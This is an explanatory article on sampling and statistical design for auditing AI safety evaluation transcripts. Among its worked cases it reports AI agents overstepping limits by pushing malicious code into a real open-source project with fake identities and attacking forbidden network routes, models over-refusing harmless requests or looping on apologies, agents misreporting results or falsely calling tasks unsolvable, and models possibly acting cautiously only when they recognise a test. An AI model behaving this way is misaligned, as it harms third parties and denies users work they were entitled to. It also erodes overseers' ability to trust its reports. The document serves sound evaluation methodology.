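# Sampling and statistical design for item-level audits of AI safety behavior

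## What an item-level audit is and why it has to sample

AI developers and government institutes test a model's safety by running it through many scenarios and recording what it does. They usually report a score, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused. In an item-level audit, the auditor reads the full record of individual test cases and decides, for each one, what the model did and whether it did so for the right reason. An *item* is the unit that receives one verdict. In most of what follows, it is a transcript, which logs the model's instructions, reasoning, actions and tool outputs on one scenario. A *careful review* is a labor-intensive examination of one item, through expert judgment or extensive testing, and the auditor treats its verdict as the reference. Test runs produce thousands of transcripts and a careful review can take hours, so the auditor reviews a sample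 and uses it to draw conclusions about the rest.

### A case: 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts

In October 2025, Jerome Wynne and Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*. Their team had run each of nine models ten times on each of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. Newer models solved more exercises, and the newest model from each of two developers solved 55% of them at least once.

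The team manually read only a selection of failed attempts from ten exercises. They noticed that some models refused to work and others gave up partway and asked the user for help. Programs then counted messages and tool calls across the whole set. The team also ran keyword searches on a subset and had a second language model label each message in it. For 90 long transcripts, the labelling cost about £30 per question, or about 33 pence per transcript.

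The team found the worst fault through the message counts. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which the team calls B4, ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variations on an apology and refusal. B4 typically sent these through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring had recorded these refusals as failures to solve the exercise. The team concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve exercises it had never tried.

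The 30% figure is reliable, at least as a lower bound. A program checked every one of B4's attempts, so the figure has no sampling error, and any less conspicuous refusals would only raise it. The team has no such figure for most of what they noticed while reading transcripts. They list the loose protocol for manual review among the study's limitations and suggest that a tighter one could define a sampling procedure to bound how common a feature is across the full set.

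### Outcome and process

The count also doesn't show why B4 refused. This matters more in a safety test, where refusal is the desired outcome, because a model that refuses will pass whether it recognized the harm in the request or reacted to a keyword.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can refuse harmful requests for the wrong reason. The researchers had a language model remove the harmful intent from requests used in refusal training while keeping the rest of the wording. A request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet "legally and securely". Before refusal training, a version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After training on harmful requests alone it refused all of them, and after training that also gave weight to ordinary harmless requests it still refused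 71%. Yet on three benchmarks of harmful requests, a version trained on such a mixture let through at most 1.4%, so an outcome score would have rated it close to perfect. These were small, older models that the researchers trained themselves, so the percentages should not be applied to current products, but those products could also refuse for the wrong reason.

The gap is wider for agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same outcome as one that never considered it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes research agents that claim results their own code does not produce. This failure isn't visible in the final report, so someone has to compare the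 report with the code and the logs to catch it.

A *process check* is the part of a careful review that tests whether the behavior came about in the way described in the safety claim. It is what makes the review labor-intensive. A program can score an outcome with a string match, but a process check requires someone to read the whole transcript and often to compare it with other files or run further tests, and a second person should confirm the verdict. *MAADBench* (2026) puts the labor for one earlier collection of labelled agent transcripts at about 115 person-minutes per transcript: 35 for the main annotator and 20 for each of four rounds of verification. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), reviewers of long computer sessions, recorded by people rather than agents, spent 1.7 hours on a first review and 1.2 hours on a second-stage review. Narrower questions take less time. Annotators for *Counsel*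 (2026) needed 20 to 30 minutes per transcript, but they mainly had to assess flags already raised by an automated judge.

Using a language model to do the reading lowers the cost, but there is still a limit to how many records an audit can read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) used one model instance to read each transcript closely, and its budget still ran out at 96 records.

### Review practice since 2025

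In April 2026 the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), the evaluation group METR and several other organizations pooled their experience in a guide. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out this sequence:

1. State the purpose of the analysis.
2. Put the transcripts in a structured database.
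3. Explore them, by hand and by program.
4. Narrow the question to signals that a reader could point to in a transcript.
5. Build a scanner, a program that looks for those signals.
6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results.

The guide's worked example is again refusal on cybersecurity exercises. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in varied language. The team replaced the search with a language model that sorted transcripts into four grades, from an earnest attempt to persistent refusal. They then labelled 400 transcripts themselves, and the model's grades matched 99% of their labels. When they went through the results, they still found a behavior that their definition had covered badly, in which some models abandoned the task while claiming that it was unsolvable.

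This clearly improves on the 2025 study, which only spot-checked its automated labels. Dubois and colleagues also tell evaluators to review transcripts that the scanner did not flag, since missed cases can only be found there, and they warn that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence. They give little guidance on how many items to review. They labelled a quarter of their data because an earlier project had done so, and they list the right sample size for validation among the field's open questions.

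### Twenty thousand transcripts and 300 reviews

Suppose a developer has run an agent through 20,000 different scenarios, with one transcript from each. A careful review takes two hours per transcript, so reviewing them all would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 years for one person working full time. The auditor can pay for 300 reviews, or 600 hours of work.

The 20,000 transcripts are the *population*, the set of items the claim is about. The *unsafe rate* is the share of them that a correct, careful review would find unsafe. The auditor draws from a *sampling frame*, an actual list or stream of items, which should match the population but sometimes doesn't, for example because crashed runs are missing. In a simple random sample, every set of 300 transcripts has the same chance of selection. Each transcript's *inclusion probability*, its known chance of being selected for careful review,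 is then 300/20,000, or 1.5%.

Inclusion probabilities need not be equal. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of warning signs in agent runs, drew 125 failed runs from each of four lists, in an order unrelated to their content. The shortest list held 365 runs and the longest 2,318, so a run had a 34% chance of selection on the shortest list and a 5% chance on the longest. A plain average over all 500 runs would give the shortest list far too much weight. Because the probabilities are known, an analyst can correct this by weighting the runs.

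Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 transcripts are unsafe, a rate of 5% that the auditor does not know. A random sample of 300 will contain 15 unsafe transcripts on average. The standard deviation of that count, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about √(300 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.8. In roughly 19 audits out of 20, the auditor will find between 8 and 22 unsafe transcripts and estimate a rate between 2.7% and 7.3%. The population size barely affects this spread, which would be practically the same with two million transcripts at the same rate.

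The auditor sees one such result and infers the unsafe rate from it. If the count is 15, a 95% *confidence interval* for the unsafe rate runs from roughly 3% to 8%, or about 600 to 1,600 transcripts. The 95% means that if the audit were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Suppose instead that the auditor picks the 300 transcripts that look most suspicious and finds 60 of them unsafe. The unsafe rate across all 20,000 could be anywhere from 0.3%, if the 19,700 unread transcripts are all safe, to 98.8%, if they are all unsafe. The unread transcripts probably have a lower unsafe rate than the 300, but that assumes suspicious-looking transcripts are more likely to be unsafe, which the 300 verdicts cannot test. A random sample leaves just as many transcripts unread, but the auditor can calculate the chance that it is misleading. If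 10% of the population were unsafe, a random sample of 300 would contain 15 or fewer unsafe transcripts in fewer than 1 in 200 audits.

An *automated judge*, a cheap program that scores every item, could read all 20,000 transcripts, but it would make errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe items that a check flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe items that it passes. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured both for scanners that looked for faults in the tests themselves. One scanner, which searched for cases where the model could get at the answers, had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84. A judge with the same rates would flag 700 of the 1,000 unsafe transcripts and 3,040 of the 19,000 safe ones. It would therefore flag 18.7% of all transcripts, although only 5% are unsafe.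 Having the judge read more transcripts would not reduce this error, but careful reviews of a random sample can estimate its size and allow a correction.

### Finding failures, estimating their rate, ruling out a rate

How the auditor should use the 300 reviews depends on their purpose. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the goal of an analysis determines its burden of proof. Their example is a search for cases where a coding agent deleted a database. A few confirmed incidents may be enough for this purpose, and false alarms are easy to weed out by hand, so the auditor should focus on missing as few cases as possible.

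Hand-picking transcripts is the right method for finding failures. The auditor reads the ones most likely to show trouble, such as flagged transcripts, runs that hit a limit, and suspiciously fast successes. Random sampling works badly for this purpose. If 20 of the 20,000 transcripts are unsafe, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any of them. However, a targeted search can't estimate the failure rate, and finding nothing is only weak evidence that there are no failures. Most of the hand reading in the 2025 cybersecurity study was targeted, and it served its purpose well.

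To estimate the rate, auditors need a sample with known inclusion probabilities that is large enough to give a usefully narrow interval. Mohl and colleagues calculate that reviewing about 200 transcripts keeps the margin of error under five percentage points when the true rate is below 10%.

Ruling out a rate above some limit also needs such a sample, but only the top of the range matters. The auditor fixes the limit in advance, then checks whether the *upper confidence bound* falls below it. This bound is calculated so that, over repeated audits, it lies above the true rate at least 95% of the time. With 15 unsafe transcripts in 300, the estimate is 5% but the bound is between 7% and 8%, so the auditor cannot rule out a rate of 6%. With none in 300, the bound drops to about 1%, so the population could still contain about 200 unsafe transcripts.

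Showing that the violation rate is below a modest limit can take fewer reviews than estimating the rate well. The same researchers calculate that about 75 human-reviewed transcripts with no violations found are enough to rule out a rate of 5% or more, even if reviewers catch only 80% of violations. Measuring a scanner's sensitivity takes far more work because it requires around 100 confirmed violations, which at a rate of 10% means screening about 1,000 transcripts.

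These purposes compete for the same 300 reviews, but an auditor can compromise by reviewing flagged transcripts at a higher rate than unflagged ones and weighting the results afterwards, as Mohl and colleagues did. The auditor will find more failures than in a simple random sample, and can still estimate a rate as long as every transcript in the population had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

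## Defining the population, the item and the verdict

Before reading any transcripts, the auditor has to decide which runs belong to the population, what counts as one item, and which findings make an item unsafe. Each decision can change the unsafe rate severalfold, even if the model's behavior stays the same.

### One evaluation, several rates

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations during one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models, deliberately given internet access, tried to break into simulated networks. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions (those beyond the scope of the test) in 10 of the runs.

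The obvious unit here is the run. Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 15%. AISI reviewed all 122 runs, so the 8.2% has no sampling error as a description of them, although reviewers may have missed something. The interval applies to the wider population of runs that the same mix of models would produce if AISI repeated the test under the same conditions. It assumes that the runs were independent, which isn't quite true, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents used.

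Dividing the 19 catalogued actions by the 122 runs gives, at best, an average of 0.16 actions per run. This is not a 15.6% rate, because one run can contribute many actions. If a single agent had taken 200 unsanctioned actions, the same division would give more than 160%. The average also depends on how finely the analyst divides the activity. Opening a fake account, submitting code and emailing the maintainer could count as one action or three. AISI cautions that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and arose mainly from one sustained line of activity. A rate per action would have to divide by every action the agents took, sanctioned or not.

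The 8.2% also combines results from very different models. Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, a restricted-access Anthropic model, as the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Runs counted | With unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |
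| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If Mythos 5 had made 100 of the 122 runs, the same behavior would have produced a pooled rate of about 17%. The pooled rate is therefore hard to use for anything except describing this one test.

Two other figures from the incident are higher. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. That rate covers a different population (runs with a faulty task) and a different behavior. Anthropic also restarted the model from a particular point in a transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project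 in test* reports that it began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% measures how likely the attack was once a run had reached that point, so it doesn't conflict with 9 runs out of 43.

Someone could truthfully quote 8%, 21%, 70% or 83% for this one incident, so readers can interpret the number only if the report states the unit, the model and the conditions alongside it.

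### Choosing the unit

Dubois and colleagues distinguish signals in a single message, in a whole transcript, and across a population of transcripts. If an agent refuses a harmful request in its third message and carries it out in its fortieth, an audit that counts by message would record a refusal, while one that counts by transcript would record an unsafe run.

Counting by message or action also gives long runs more weight. In the 2025 cybersecurity study, for example, long apology loops made up only 30% of model B4's runs but would probably dominate any count of its messages.

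The unit should depend on the claim the audit is meant to support. If a monitoring program has to approve or block each step an agent takes, its designers need a rate per action. For a chatbot that answers single questions, a rate per response is natural. Harm from an agent usually builds up over many steps, so the run is a better unit, and it is the one used for the 20,000 transcripts here. A company that wants to know how many of its customers will encounter a failure needs a rate per user, which requires knowing how often each customer uses the product and for what.

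Repeated runs raise a similar choice. In the worked example of Dubois and colleagues, agents attempted 40 exercises ten times each, for a total of 400 runs. A claim about the exercises still rests on 40 items, because the ten runs on each exercise are not independent evidence about the other exercises.

### How often a prompt fails, and how many prompts ever fail

A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so each prompt has its own chance of producing an unsafe response. Averaging these chances over all prompts gives the rate of unsafe responses. The share of prompts that ever produce an unsafe response can be far larger.

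Suppose again that 1,000 of the 20,000 transcripts are unsafe, with one transcript per scenario. Two very different agents could produce this result:

- Agent A always fails on the same 1,000 scenarios and never fails on the others.
- Agent B has a 5% chance of failing on every scenario.

Both have an unsafe rate of 5% per run. If the developer ran every scenario ten times, agent A would still fail on 5% of scenarios, but agent B would fail at least once on about 40% of them. After 100 runs, the figures would be 5% and 99%. A scenario with failure chance *p* produces at least one failure in *N* independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the share of scenarios that fail at least once is the average of this probability over all scenarios.

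Because each scenario ran only once, even a careful review of the existing 20,000 transcripts could not tell the two agents apart by their rates. The difference matters for repairs because agent A's developer can look for what the 1,000 scenarios have in common, while agent B's failures have no such pattern.

The difference between the agents matters for users too. Someone who gives either agent 20 randomly picked scenarios has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they instead run one randomly picked scenario 20 times, the chance is still about 64% with agent B but only 5% with agent A. Users also don't pick tasks at random, so a failure rate that weights all scenarios equally may be too high or too low for them.

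The share of prompts that "ever" fail has no fixed meaning unless the auditor states the number of attempts per prompt. If every prompt has some small chance of failing, that share approaches 100% as the attempts increase. The auditor should also state the model's settings, especially its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared ordinary benchmark testing with repeated sampling on one set of about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. The benchmark-style test used three responses per prompt at temperature zero. The repeated-sampling test used temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 to estimate the chance of failure per response. Models with comparable scores on the benchmark-style test could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling.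 The method treats repeated responses as independent, which Broadwater describes as a practical approximation. Measuring a very small chance of failure on any one prompt takes more than a handful of repeats.

### Which runs belong to the population

A sample can only support claims about the list it was drawn from. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incomplete list. The company had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three incidents of unauthorized access to real systems. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, in which the models also had internet access. A larger sample from the original list could not have included the fourth incident, because the missing transcripts had no chance of selection.

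Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This was a sensible way to search for incidents, but the larger population would make a poor denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one per 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one per 120 million. This 2,500-fold difference does not measure a change in the model's safety. Fewer than 2% of the transcripts in the wider set had been flagged for signs of internet access, so most of the rest probably offered no opportunity for this failure. A developer could lower almost any unsafe rate by adding runs in which the failure could not occur. To prevent this, the auditor should limit the population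 to runs in which the behavior was possible, and define "possible" before looking at the verdicts.

Auditors also need to decide whether to include unfinished runs. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs when they built their database of 1,247 transcripts, and they advise making such choices according to the goals of the analysis. Removing these runs may be reasonable when the question is whether a model can solve an exercise, but in a safety audit it could remove the worst cases. XenoSpectrum reports that in the GitHub attack, Mythos 5 kept going until it reached its token limit, a cap on the amount of text it could process. A filter that treats runs cut off by a limit as incomplete would have removed that transcript.

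Suppose the developer's 20,000 transcripts leave out 400 runs that crashed. If 1,000 of the 20,000 are unsafe and all 400 crashed runs were too, the unsafe rate is 6.9% instead of 5%. The auditor can either recover the crashed runs and include them, or state that the claim covers only completed runs.

### Combining several checks into one verdict

A careful review often includes more than one process check. To test the claim that a model refuses harmful requests because it recognizes the harm, a reviewer might check whether the model identifies the harm in its reasoning, whether it still refuses when a harmful request contains no alarming words, and whether it helps once the harmful purpose is gone. The auditor needs a rule for combining these results into one verdict on the item.

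Under an "all must pass" rule, an item counts as safe only if every check passes, while under an "any failure counts" rule, it counts as unsafe if at least one check fails. The two rules are equivalent if every check ends in a pass or a fail. They can differ when a check ends without a result, because that check prevents the item from counting as safe under the first rule but does not make it unsafe under the second.

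Suppose a reviewer applies three checks to 300 items, and each check passes 270, fails 18 and leaves 12 undetermined. The rate also depends on whether the checks have trouble with the same items:

| How the results overlap | Items with at least one failure | Items that do not pass every check |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks agree on every item | 18 (6%) | 30 (10%) |
| No item has trouble on more than one check | 54 (18%) | 90 (30%) |

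Three checks that each fail 6% of items can yield an overall failure rate anywhere from 6% to 30%. Under these rules, adding a check can raise the rate but never lower it, so an auditor who adds a fourth check next year should not compare the new rate with the old one. Publishing each check's results separately would let readers compare the three checks that stayed the same.

Grading the severity of each item keeps more information than a yes-or-no verdict. Mohl and colleagues, whose reviewers looked for faults in tests rather than unsafe behavior, used four grades: 0 for no evidence of a violation, 1 for potential but inconclusive evidence, 2 for a clear violation with no apparent effect on the test's validity, and 3 for a clear violation that changed whether tasks passed or failed. To get a rate from these grades, the auditor must choose a cutoff. If 300 items included 24 with grade 1,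 17 with grade 2 and 9 with grade 3, the rate would be 16.7% counting grades 1 to 3, 8.7% counting grades 2 and 3, and 3% counting only grade 3.

A safety auditor should be careful about copying this scale, because grade 1 measures doubt and grades 2 and 3 measure seriousness. An agent that may have tried to steal credentials would get a lower grade than one that clearly broke a trivial rule. It is better to record separately how serious the behavior would be and how strong the evidence is.

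The rule must also cover items where the outcome was bad but the model seems to have an excuse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the original evaluation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating undesired behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure (a failure to act as the developers intend), even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

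It is safer to count an unsafe outcome as unsafe even when the process finding is favorable, though a failed process check can count against a safe outcome. An agent that sincerely believes nobody is real may have shown less about how it treats real people, but a reviewer has only the model's stated reasoning as evidence of that belief, and here that reasoning was a poor guide. The reviewer can still record the apparent belief for anyone investigating the cause.

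### Rubrics and second reviews

A rubric, the written instructions for reaching a verdict, should define each verdict by what a reviewer can point to in the transcript. For the check on whether a model recognized harm, "pass" might require that the model names the harm in its reasoning before it refuses. "Fail" might mean that it cites only a word or a topic, and "undetermined" that the transcript contains no relevant reasoning. Without an "undetermined" category, some reviewers will pass items that lack relevant reasoning and others will fail them.

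New behaviors will still turn up that the rubric doesn't cover, as Dubois and colleagues found with their refusal grades. It helps to try the rubric first on transcripts outside the audit sample. Mohl and colleagues similarly developed their scanners on one set of transcripts and froze them before testing them on another. If the auditor changes the rubric halfway through the 300 reviews, someone has to review the earlier items again, or the final rate will mix two definitions.

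Even with a good rubric, reviewers disagree. Suppose two reviewers independently read the same 100 transcripts. They both call 92 safe and 2 unsafe, and each calls 3 transcripts unsafe that the other calls safe. Their overall agreement is high, at 94%, but they agree on only 2 of the 8 transcripts that at least one of them called unsafe.

Most of the 94% agreement arises because unsafe items are rare. Each reviewer calls 95% of the items safe, so two people assigning verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa also depends on how common unsafe verdicts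 are, so the auditor should publish the four counts as well (both safe, both unsafe, and each of the two kinds of disagreement).

How the reviewers settle disagreements determines the rate. It is 8% if an item counts as unsafe when either reviewer says so, and 2% if both must say so. Discussion or a third reviewer usually gives a rate in between. For a claim that the unsafe rate is low, a reasonable default is to keep the more serious verdict unless a third reviewer can use the transcript to identify a specific mistake in it. The auditor should keep the original verdicts in any case, since a consensus may only reflect who argued more confidently.

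Mohl and colleagues divided 770 development transcripts among five reviewers, who met to reach a consensus on ambiguous cases. This concentrates effort on the cases reviewers feel unsure about, but it won't catch a reviewer who is confident and wrong. To catch those errors, a second reviewer needs to judge a random selection of items, including apparently easy ones, without seeing the first verdict.

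Reviewers also should not see an automated judge's output before recording their own verdict. In that study, reviewers had access to the scanner's output for the test set of 742 transcripts. This was justified because some faults were difficult or impossible for people to find unaided, but it may also have drawn their verdicts toward the scanner's and made the scanner look more accurate. Reviewers could avoid most of this problem by recording a verdict before opening the scanner's output, then recording any change.

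Reading 100 transcripts twice takes 200 of the 300 reviews and leaves 100 for other transcripts, so the audit covers 200 transcripts instead of 300. That widens the margin of sampling error by about 22%. The wider margin is probably worth accepting when reviewers disagree as much as in this example, because reading more transcripts once each would not shrink the gap between 2% and 8%. If a rubric has already produced close agreement, 30 or 40 second reviews might be enough to check that it still does. Close agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are accurate, though, because two people who follow the same faulty rubric will make the same mistakes.

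### When the review reaches no verdict

Some items remain undecided even after careful review, especially in process checks. In August, AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and described the evidence as mixed. By October, AISI and Anthropic had both published detailed follow-up studies. They agreed that newer models showed far less of the behavior than Mythos 5, but not on why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested better training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they recognized a test. The outcomes were safe, but the process remained undetermined after more work than most auditors could put into a single item.

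Suppose that 297 of the 300 reviewed transcripts have safe outcomes. Of these 297, reviewers find that 240 pass the process check, 30 fail, and 27 are undetermined. If the other verdicts are correct, the share of safe outcomes in the sample with the right process is between 80.8% (240/297, if all 27 undetermined transcripts had the wrong process) and 89.9% (267/297, if all 27 had the right one).

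This range describes only the reviewed items, so it is not a confidence interval and does not include sampling error. Ten times as many reviews with the same proportions would reduce sampling error by about two-thirds, but the range would still be 9.1 percentage points wide. Only a better review method or more evidence on the undetermined items can narrow the range.

Dropping the 27 undetermined items and reporting 240 out of 270, or 88.9%, assumes that they resemble the rest, so that 24 of them would have passed and 3 would have failed. The result is close to the top of the possible range. Nothing in the verdicts supports this assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it. Reviewers may fail to reach a verdict because the transcript is unusually long, the model's reasoning contradicts itself, or the model gives no reason for its refusal. Any of these could be more common when the process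 is wrong. If only a third of the 27 would have passed, the share falls to 83.8%.

The opposite policy is to count every undetermined item as a failure. Broadwater counts any response not labeled "safe and coherent" as a failure, including those labeled "unknown" or "gibberish". This is a cautious way to show that a failure rate is low, but it is less suitable for comparing models, because a model whose responses are merely harder to classify will appear less safe.

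How the auditor treats these items can matter more than anything else in the audit. Of the 300 reviewed transcripts, 3 (1%) have unsafe outcomes. Adding the 30 that failed process checks raises the count to 33 (11%), and adding the 27 undetermined transcripts raises it to 60 (20%). The auditor should publish all three counts and include the undetermined items in the final bound instead of removing them beforehand.

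If there is money left, the auditor can examine some of the 27 undetermined items for longer. Choosing them at random matters because the ones that look easiest to resolve may differ from the others. If a longer examination settles nine randomly chosen items and three of them pass, the best guess is that 9 of the 27 would pass. That gives an overall pass rate of 249 out of 297, or 83.8%. Nine items are too few for a precise correction, but this result would cast doubt on the 88.9% obtained by dropping the undetermined items.

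## How many items to review

Once the population, item and verdict are defined, the auditor can calculate how many careful reviews the claim needs. The calculation depends on whether the claim estimates how common a feature is or shows that it is rarer than some limit. Both calculations assume that the auditor picks items at random, that every review reaches the correct verdict, and that the verdicts are independent. If many scenarios are near-copies, the auditor needs more reviews than these calculations give.

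### Estimating a common feature

Suppose the auditor wants to know how often the model remarks, somewhere in a transcript, that it may be in a test. If a share *p* of all transcripts have this feature, the share in a random sample of *n* transcripts varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Unless the feature is very rare or nearly universal, the sample share roughly follows a bell curve and falls within 1.96 standard deviations of *p* in 95% of samples. The margin of error *e* is therefore

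*e* = 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*².

The auditor doesn't know *p* in advance, but *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.5, so using 0.5 gives a large enough sample whatever the true rate is. A margin of 10 percentage points requires about 96 reviews, and a margin of 5 points requires 385. Halving the margin requires about four times as many reviews. With the 300 reviews in the running example, the margin is at most 5.7 points.

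A margin of 5 percentage points is good enough for a rate of 40% but useless for a rate of 1%. For rare features, setting the margin as a fraction of the rate makes more sense. For a margin of half the rate, the formula gives 292 reviews at a rate of 5% and 1,522 at 1%.

### Why the formula fails near zero

After the review, the simplest interval is the sample share plus or minus the margin, calculated with the sample share in place of *p*. If none of 300 transcripts is unsafe, this gives 0% plus or minus 0%, as if the auditor had proved that the model never fails. If one is unsafe, the interval runs from −0.3% to 1.0%.

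When the true unsafe rate is 0.5%, 22% of random samples of 300 transcripts contain no unsafe ones, and each of those samples produces an interval that contains only zero. The interval should contain the true rate in 95% of audits, but it does so in only about 78%.

Statisticians have several replacements. The Wilson interval contains every rate that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed share, with the standard deviation calculated separately for each rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It excludes a rate only if a count as high as the observed one, or as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution for what the auditor believed about the rate before the audit, and updates it with the verdicts. The one below uses a uniform prior, which treats all rates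 from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

| 95% interval | 0 unsafe in 300 | 15 unsafe in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.3% | 3.1% to 8.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.2% | 2.8% to 8.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0% to 1.2% | 3.1% to 8.1% |

The choice of method hardly matters with 15 unsafe transcripts, but it can matter with none, particularly for the one-sided upper bound that a safety claim needs. For 0 in 300, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 0.99% and the Wilson bound is 0.89%. A model with a true rate just above 0.89% would produce no unsafe transcripts in 6.8% of such audits, so the Wilson bound would be too low more often than the stated 5%. The Bayesian bound depends on the prior. A uniform prior gives 0.99%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives 0.64% because it puts more weight on rates near zero. For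 a claim that a rate is below a limit, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the sensible default because its error rate never exceeds the stated 5%.

### Ruling out a rate with no failures

When the auditor finds no unsafe items, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound has a simple derivation. If a share *p* of items is unsafe, *n* independent items are all safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor looks for the rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke:

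(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

If items fail at rate *p*, then *n* independently sampled items all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability is 5% when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, that is about 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. A clean sample would be even less likely at any higher failure rate, so after *n* clean reviews the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

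| Limit to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Rule of three | Hours at two per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 118 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 5,990 |

The budget of 300 reviews is just enough for a 1% limit. A 0.1% limit would take one reviewer more than three years. Changing the confidence level affects the number of reviews much less than changing the limit does. For a 1% limit, the auditor needs 230 clean reviews at 90% confidence and 459 at 99%.

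These numbers apply only if reviewers find no unsafe transcripts. One unsafe transcript in 300 raises the bound from 0.99% to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

### Plans that allow a failure or two

Manufacturers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A buyer of fuses cannot test each one, because the test destroys it. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed methods for deciding whether to accept a batch after testing a sample, a practice known as acceptance sampling. The buyer chooses a sample size and an *acceptance number*, the largest number of defects in the sample at which the batch still passes. The buyer risks accepting a bad batch, and the manufacturer risks having a good one rejected.

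Financial auditors adapted the idea and call it attribute sampling. To test whether a company's staff approve invoices properly, an auditor chooses a tolerable rate of unapproved invoices, draws a sample and counts the exceptions. For a tolerable rate of 5%, a confidence level of 95% and no expected exceptions, the sample size is 59, as in the table above.

The manufacturer's risk matters in AI audits too. Suppose the limit is 1% and a model's true unsafe rate is 0.5%. If the audit reviews 299 items and allows no unsafe ones, the model will fail about 78% of the time. Even a model with a true rate of 0.1% will fail about one audit in four. To pass 95% of the time, a model would need a rate of about 1 in 5,800, which is nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

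Allowing a few failures and taking a larger sample reduces this risk. For an acceptance number *c*, the auditor finds the smallest sample size *n* for which a model with a 1% unsafe rate would produce *c* or fewer failures at most 5% of the time.

| Reviews | Failures allowed | Passes if true rate is 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
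| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

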